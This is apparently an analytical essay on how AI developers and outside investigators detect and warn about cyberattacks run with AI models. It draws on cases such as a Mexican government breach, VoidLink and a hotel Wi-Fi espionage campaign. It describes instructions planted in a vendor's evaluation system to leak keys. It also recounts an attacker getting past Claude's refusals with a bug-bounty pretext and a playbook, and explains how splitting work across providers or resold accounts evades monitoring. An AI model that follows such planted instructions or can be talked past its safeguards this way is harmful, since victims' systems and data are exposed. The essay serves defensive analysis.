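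The zero-day that Google reported is the best candidate for an attack stopped before it started. Several criminals were planning to exploit the flaw on a mass scale. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems, though an attacker would still have needed a valid password. Google Threat Intelligence Group told the tool's maker about the flaw and worked with it to disrupt the plan.

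It is plausible, but not established, that Google's discovery prevented the exploit's use. Google writes only that the discovery "may have prevented" it, and the same summary describes the criminals as "using" the exploit.

We can also learn little from this case about monitoring a model's records, because Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini. Google found the exploit by analysing code connected with their campaign. It inferred that a model had helped because the script was full of explanatory comments, followed a textbook format and included an apparently made-up severity rating. Another company may have had evidence earlier than Google did if the criminals used its model, but no company would have had such a record if they ran an open model themselves.

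### Warning the next victims

A campaign with many victims has a separate lead time for each one, so even if the first victim learns of the attack too late, the tenth may still learn of it in time.

GTG-50020 is the clearest example. He planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system that made it reveal its keys, then tried similar methods on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Suppose the attacks were evenly spaced, one every 3.2 hours, and the first one set off the developer's alarm. If the response took 75 hours, as in the Marlow Freight example, he would have attacked 24 of the 30 by then, and the developer could have warned only the other six in time. If the developer had instead sent one notice to every AI company it could think of as soon as an analyst confirmed the alarm, after eight hours, it could have warned 27. This would have been possible because the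 targets were all in one industry and the method hardly changed.

Breaches of software suppliers offer a similar opportunity. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and used its systems to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A developer who saw this happening could alert the supplier, which could then warn its customers without the developer having to identify each one. The alert would need to come before the bulk theft. In another breach that Anthropic describes, that theft followed within hours.

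When an attacker uses a stolen AI key, the developer immediately knows who one victim is, because the key belongs to one of its customers. Anthropic says the criminals took all of these keys from customers' systems and never broke into Anthropic's. The developer should be able to reach that customer in much less than 45 hours, and the customer may be able to trace how the key was stolen and find the rest of the intrusion.

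Anthropic says it notified affected organisations in the GTG-1002 case and worked with victims in the ShinyHunters case. It doesn't say whether it contacted any organisation before the attack on that organisation began.

A developer can also protect people without knowing who they are. GTG-10007 had agents searching for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The equipment's makers could protect every user by fixing the flaws, as in Google's case. In its account of this group, Anthropic mentions bans and extra monitoring but doesn't say whether it told the makers.

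Developers can also warn strangers by publishing indicators, which are details that security teams can search for, such as internet addresses. Martin contrasts Anthropic's report with OpenAI's similar ones because Anthropic's includes these details. The Russian campaign shows that some of them can quickly lose their value. The spies' agents checked whether security products were detecting their malware. If so, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the program until it went undetected, then put it on a server ready for use. Any change to a file changes its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so a list of known hashes won't catch the new version. Some of the malware also froze security updates on the infected computer, so a new warning could not reach its defences.

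Automated rebuilding challenges the expectation of Hutchins and colleagues that attackers would reuse old tools to avoid the expense of new ones. Anthropic argues that it shifts the burden back to the defender.

The speed of the rebuilding is less certain. Anthropic's written account of the case doesn't include the reported figure of 130 days of automatic rebuilding. ReversingLabs, a malware analysis company, received five builds of one component in 25 days, each with a different hash, though it can't tell whether AI produced them. At that rate, a hash would be out of date in about five days, half the time Anthropic spent investigating GTG-1002.

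But ReversingLabs also compared the files by similarity and found that the five builds were only two variants. The attackers had changed the hash more often than the underlying code, so an indicator based on similarity could have kept working for longer than one based on an exact match. The argument about reuse still holds, but more weakly.

A public report usually comes too late to help the current victims. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published its report in November. ReversingLabs says it had classified malware from the Russian campaign weeks before Anthropic's report came out. Private notices may have gone out much sooner in both cases, but without their dates nobody can say how much warning they gave.

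### Better detectors for the next attacker

After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It also added monitoring after the GTG-10007 case. Anthropic shared some results from its study of banned accounts with Verizon for Verizon's 2026 data breach report, so that other defenders could learn from them.

Developers get this benefit even from campaigns they catch too late to stop, because they can see what the early requests looked like and know how each campaign ended. Such cases are the best available source for the probabilities that a stage tracker needs.

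The rebuilding loop in the Russian campaign is a promising warning sign. In each round, an agent changed a file that a security product had detected, then tested it again, all before the spies sent that version to a victim. This automation makes hashes less useful to victims, but it gives the model's developer repeated signs of tool building. A hired tester may run the same loop but would have less reason to connect it to a server that imitates a government organisation.

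Background checks on users would not have settled every case. One ShinyHunters attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. One member of GTG-10007 had been an intern at a security firm and was interviewing for a job at another. Either might have passed for a genuine security professional, and some of their work may have been legitimate.

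Nobody outside Anthropic can tell yet whether the new detectors raise alarms sooner than the old ones. The company says that GTG-1002's way of operating has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and the campaigns it reported in 2026 still got as far as stealing data. Campaigns stopped earlier may have gone unreported, so this doesn't prove that the detectors failed. Anthropic could test each new detector by running it on the old logs in the order the requests arrived and measuring how many hours before the first theft it would have raised an alarm. It would also have to run the detector on a large sample of harmless accounts, including those of real penetration testers, to check that it doesn't raise early alarms simply by flagging everyone.

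## What investigators outside the developers found

A developer can test a new detector only on campaigns it already knows about. Victims, security firms and rival companies sometimes find campaigns the developer doesn't know about, and their evidence can be used to check how much developers see and how soon. In two cases from the winter of 2025–26, investigators obtained the attacker's files, which record what he asked an AI system to do and when.

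### The breach of Mexican government systems

On 25 February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that someone had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of Mexican government data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. According to Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026), Gambit's researchers were trying out new ways to observe hackers online when they found publicly accessible material from recent attacks, including long conversations between the attacker and Claude.

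The attacker wrote in Spanish and told Claude that he was pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Claude warned him about malicious intent. When he added instructions to delete logs and command history, Claude objected that a genuine bounty hunter would not need to hide his actions. He then stopped discussing it and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got him past the refusals. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, although it still refused some requests.

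Bloomberg reported that the campaign lasted roughly a month, but later accounts describe a longer one. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), an analysis of files from the attacker's server, dates the first intrusion activity to 27 December 2025. The security company Check Point, summarising Gambit's findings, reports that the campaign ended in mid-February and compromised nine agencies.

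Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, to examine the attack on Monterrey's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to industrial control systems, recognised its importance without prompting, and tried long lists of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

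Claude also wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, and kept revising it as parts failed. Tool building therefore continued after the break-in, which the earlier stage tracker allows for.

### When the two developers acted

Bloomberg gives no date for either company's response. Anthropic's representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. That order suggests Anthropic learned of the campaign from Gambit, in which case its own monitoring had missed thousands of commands over about seven weeks. But Anthropic may have banned some of the accounts earlier without connecting them to Mexico. OpenAI said it had identified the attacker's attempts to misuse its models, and it thanked Gambit for getting in touch, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or Gambit noticed them first.

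According to Dragos, Gambit recovered the files in late February, after the theft. If Anthropic acted only then, it was too late to give early warning of the theft. But that left little time before Bloomberg's story, which already contained both companies' replies, so Gambit may have had some of the material earlier.

The attacker revealed his intent early, when he asked Claude to delete the logs. If he did so on 27 December and triggered an alert by the end of that day, a 75-hour response like the one in the Marlow Freight example would have ended at 03:00 on 31 December, before the break-in at the water utility. But the developer would not have known to warn the utility, because the attacker seems to have chosen some of his targets along the way. He kept asking Claude where else he could find government identities. Closing his account was the more promising response, though he was also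 using ChatGPT. Magnet's inventory would have missed the request to delete the logs, because Claude refused it.

OpenAI also said that its tools refused the attacker's requests, but Gambit says that ChatGPT advised him on moving between computers, which passwords he needed and how likely he was to be caught. Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed the data he collected and written structured reports in Spanish. Both accounts could be true if ChatGPT refused the openly hostile requests and answered the rest. Sorting stolen records looks much like office work if the monitoring didn't cover the break-in.

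Some of the alleged victims dispute that they were breached. Bloomberg reports that Mexico's tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, that the electoral institute had identified no unauthorised access in recent months, and that the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. The Monterrey utility said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but this doesn't contradict Dragos, which dates the break-in to January.

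The attacker's files support Gambit's account. Oasis Security found extracted personal records and internal passwords in them, which are better evidence than a model's claim of success. But all three firms worked from the attacker's files, and Dragos received its material through Gambit, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be. An outside examination of the victims' systems could settle the dispute.

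### VoidLink

VoidLink is a set of malicious programs for controlling Linux computers, with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reconstructs how its author built it. The researchers found the first samples in December 2025 and, they later recalled, assumed that a team had worked on it for months. They then found a directory the author had left open on his server, containing source code, plans and files that his AI coding assistant, TRAE SOLO, had saved automatically.

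The earliest plan for VoidLink is dated 27 November 2025. It describes 20 weeks of work by three teams, but a model wrote the plan and the teams probably did not exist. A test report from 4 December shows a working program of more than 88,000 lines. To check their explanation, the researchers gave the recovered specifications to a model in the same coding software, and it produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content.

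The investigators did not have the author's full conversations with the assistant, so their conclusion that one person directed the work is an inference. The seven-day timetable is better supported because it is based on dated files.

By 4 December someone had also uploaded a copy of the program to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware, and Check Point Research began its investigation from that upload. Whoever ran the model behind the assistant could have seen the plan a week earlier. If an alarm had gone off on 27 November and the response had taken 75 hours, about 93 hours would have remained before the program worked.

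Only a perceptive monitor would have raised that alarm, though. The author first told the model not to write code or give technical details of attack methods, and asked it to assess legal risks. These instructions also referred to a file named "C2 architecture", meaning command and control, but companies that make penetration-testing tools design such systems too. The later requests for code that hides inside an operating system would have been more suspicious. None of this would have identified a victim, so the useful warning would have gone to security companies.

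The author reached the model through another company's coding software, which may have been a further obstacle. Unless that company attached something like OpenAI's safety identifier to each request, the model's developer would have seen his work mixed with that of the company's other users.

### Why outsiders' cases are unusual too

Both investigations began because an attacker was careless. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a later study by Gambit, which began after three more attackers made mistakes that exposed their servers and their conversations with AI. One worked with a ransomware group and used Claude Code. Another, known as Zerofot, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to harvest keys. The third mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

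Check Point Research asks how many other malware frameworks were built with AI's help but left no such traces, and nobody knows. Developers pick notable cases to publish, and outside investigators mostly find attackers who left a server unsecured.

Researchers could still compare the two sets of cases to estimate a developer's recall. Suppose outsiders find 20 campaigns that used one company's model, and the company can show that it had already flagged 12 of them. If the 20 are a fair sample, its recall is 60%. If it has flagged 90 campaigns in all, the total number of campaigns using its model is probably about 150. Careless attackers may be easier for both outsiders and the developer to catch, so the true recall could be lower. The Mexican breach would count as a miss if Anthropic first heard of it from Gambit, but one case isn't enough to estimate recall.

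### Who noticed the hotel Wi-Fi campaign first?

In the summer of 2026, several companies published accounts of one Russian espionage campaign, part of the operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) describes attacks on captive portals, the sign-in systems for guest Wi-Fi at hotels and conference centres. The attackers redirected guests to fake Microsoft login pages or fake software updates that installed malware. Microsoft attributes the campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

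Help Net Security's *Russian hackers abuse hotel Wi-Fi networks to steal Microsoft 365 credentials* (2026) gives most of the dates, and Martin reported Anthropic's publication.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The wider operation begins |
| Early May | Earliest manipulation of Wi-Fi traffic that Microsoft reports |
| 23 July | The security firm ReliaQuest publishes its findings |
| 31 July | Microsoft publishes |
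| 10 September | Anthropic publishes |

In September, The Insider also mentioned an August report by Microsoft. The report and the July post are probably the same document, because coverage of the post includes the findings that The Insider attributed to the report.

Anthropic published 41 days after Microsoft. But The Insider's *Hackers linked to Russia’s Foreign Intelligence Service intercepted hotel Wi-Fi worldwide* says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped Microsoft with its investigation, so at least one person at Anthropic must have known about the campaign by the end of July. Microsoft may have found infected computers and asked the developers to search their records, or a developer may have seen the spies' requests and alerted Microsoft. The order of publication fits either explanation, but dated messages between the companies would show which is correct.

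The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says* reports that Microsoft first observed the campaign in early May. Microsoft may not have noticed it until later. Investigators often discover an attack and then find older traces of it in their data, and a company may describe those traces as activity it has "observed since" the earlier date. If Microsoft did notice the campaign in early May, travellers waited about 12 weeks for its public warning.

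ReliaQuest published first but was less certain who was responsible. It saw similarities to APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, according to iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch*. Microsoft acknowledged some overlap with an earlier APT28 operation but attributed this campaign to a different Russian intelligence agency.

In July, Microsoft had not worked out how the spies got into the Wi-Fi networks. It had noticed that many of the networks used similar equipment and management systems, and it suspected that the spies had access to services the venues shared. Anthropic's report, as The Insider describes it, says the spies had broken into at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers and obtained administrators' access. If Anthropic told Microsoft this privately, the two companies could have warned every hotel that used those providers.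 If Anthropic was still piecing its logs together, they contained the answer, but it came too late to help with the July warning.

### What no developer sees in full

Attackers who divide their work among providers leave each provider with only part of the evidence. The Mexican breach is the best-documented example, because the attacker's server held material from both Claude and OpenAI's models. Zerofot also combined Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. Neither case shows how common the practice is.

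Stolen keys have appeared in several of Anthropic's own investigations, and Zerofot's key harvesting is evidence from outside the company. In principle this gap is smaller than the others, because the developer still receives the requests, though under someone else's name.

Resold access creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Anthropic has described commercial services that resell Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account as soon as Anthropic bans it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts. If an attacker sent 500 requests through that network and it assigned each to an account at random, nearly all would come from different accounts, and monitors that combine sessions only within one account would not connect them. Anthropic's evidence concerns AI laboratories that used these services to copy Claude's abilities, so it shows only that intruders could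 hide this way.

Investigators know least about models that attackers run on their own machines, because no developer has a record of the requests. They have to infer such use from the traces an attacker leaves, and these rarely show which model it was or where it ran. Investigators had this difficulty in Google's zero-day case. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore poor evidence that the practice is rare.

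### Whether attackers will leave hosted models

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a June 2026 essay, compares six sources of information about attackers' use of AI, including laboratory tests, criminal forums and the forensic study of breaches. It rates developers' logs as the clearest and most detailed source. It also warns that the logs may become less informative, because attackers will probably abandon hosted models if open models become about as cost-effective, safeguards become too restrictive, or most attacks turn out not to need the most capable models.

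The last of these already seems to be true of some attacks. Dragos found that the techniques in the Mexican intrusion were publicly documented and that Claude mainly saved the attacker time and effort. Perhaps a weaker model could have done the work, but he used hosted models anyway, apparently for convenience, so the essay's prediction looks too strong on this point. But he was careless enough to leave his conversations on an open server, and a disciplined intelligence service might choose differently.

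Safeguards slowed the attacker but didn't drive him away. He spent time arguing with Claude, found a way around its refusals, and turned to ChatGPT when Claude fell short. The essay notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 has stricter safeguards, which may be harder to evade. But an attacker could still take each refused request to an open model and keep using the hosted one for everything else. The developer would still have a record of the refused requests, but not of what he did next.

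How cost-effective a model is for an attacker depends partly on who pays for it. An attacker who runs an open model needs hardware, while one with a stolen API key uses a hosted model at the victim's expense. An open model could therefore match Claude in ability and still cost the attacker more. If companies protected their keys better, hosted models would lose some of this advantage, and some attackers might move to models that nobody monitors.

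All this evidence comes from attackers who were still using hosted models when someone found them. A better test would start with breaches that show clear signs of AI use and ask developers what share they can match to their own records. If that share fell from year to year, attackers would probably be leaving hosted models.

### Can outsiders trust the developers' reports?

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, argues in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* that security teams who ignore the developers' reports will be less prepared, because only the companies that run the models can see this activity. Some security professionals dismiss the reports as marketing, and Forrester agrees that they partly are, since AI companies want customers to see that they detected and stopped an attack. But it thinks critics are wrong to expect AI companies to write like the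 best security vendors, who seldom disclose their own breaches.

When only the developer can see the activity, its report is worth reading but is not more reliable, because nobody else can check it. The Mexican case was valuable because outsiders had the conversations and could compare them with both companies' statements.

The indicators that Anthropic published in September 2026 allow some checking, as ReversingLabs' comparison of the Russian malware shows. Investigators who find a matching file can confirm that the malware exists and perhaps when someone first used it, but not that Claude helped to write it or when Anthropic noticed.

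Indicators also can't replace the totals that Martin pointed out are missing. Outsiders would need to know how many campaigns a developer confirmed in a year, how many it flagged before the first serious harm, and how long before, to judge early warning. A company could publish these figures without identifying a victim or explaining its detectors. Agranovich's warning that companies may stop sharing is an argument for requiring companies to publish them.

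The outsiders have interests of their own. Gambit released its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and a dramatic discovery was good publicity. Mexican institutions had reasons to deny a breach. Evidence from several parties with different interests is more trustworthy than any one account, provided they didn't all get it from the same source.

### Pooling warnings

If developers compared suspicious accounts, they could reconstruct an attack that someone had split across their services. Suppose one user in 10,000 is running a campaign, and two developers each have evidence about the same user that is 100 times as likely to come from a campaign as from a harmless user. Either developer alone would estimate about a 1% chance of a campaign. Together they would estimate about 50%, if their evidence is independent.

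A penetration tester who uses both models would set off both alarms, so the real figure could be much lower, as it was for the malware and proxy detectors. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as a security firm's observation that an internet address was used in a real break-in. Neither developer could learn that from seeing more requests for malware.

AI developers already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but the forum is for companies that build the models, so a firm like Gambit or a victim like the Monterrey utility would have to contact the developers separately. Gambit did contact OpenAI, and the developers helped Microsoft with the hotel campaign, but these arrangements depend on an investigator knowing whom to ask.

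The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes a more permanent body, an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" that governments would set up to combine signals from model developers, cloud companies and others who run the infrastructure for agents. The proposal would face serious objections.

One problem is privacy, because companies would have to exchange details such as e-mail addresses or payment cards to recognise the same person on two services. Even with the 50% estimate, half of the people suspected would be innocent, and a security tester wrongly suspected by one company could lose access to every major model. Agents' logs are even more sensitive, because they may contain victims' passwords and stolen records. Companies could exchange malware features and server addresses instead of conversations, but the recipients would have less evidence for checking a suspicion.

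Commercial interests also limit sharing. The essay says developers share their findings only when it suits them, and Forrester notes that security vendors seem to require non-disclosure agreements before giving details even to customers. Victims can be just as reluctant. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement, so an exchange would often lack the date of the first harm.

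An exchange could save the most time in identifying victims, which took up part of the 45-hour delay in the Marlow Freight example. A security company that already protected Marlow Freight might recognise the server names in the log immediately. But if the developer sent the names to every security company, outsiders could learn of the breach before Marlow Freight did. A safer design would let each company check the names automatically against its own clients' systems and alert a person only if there was a match.
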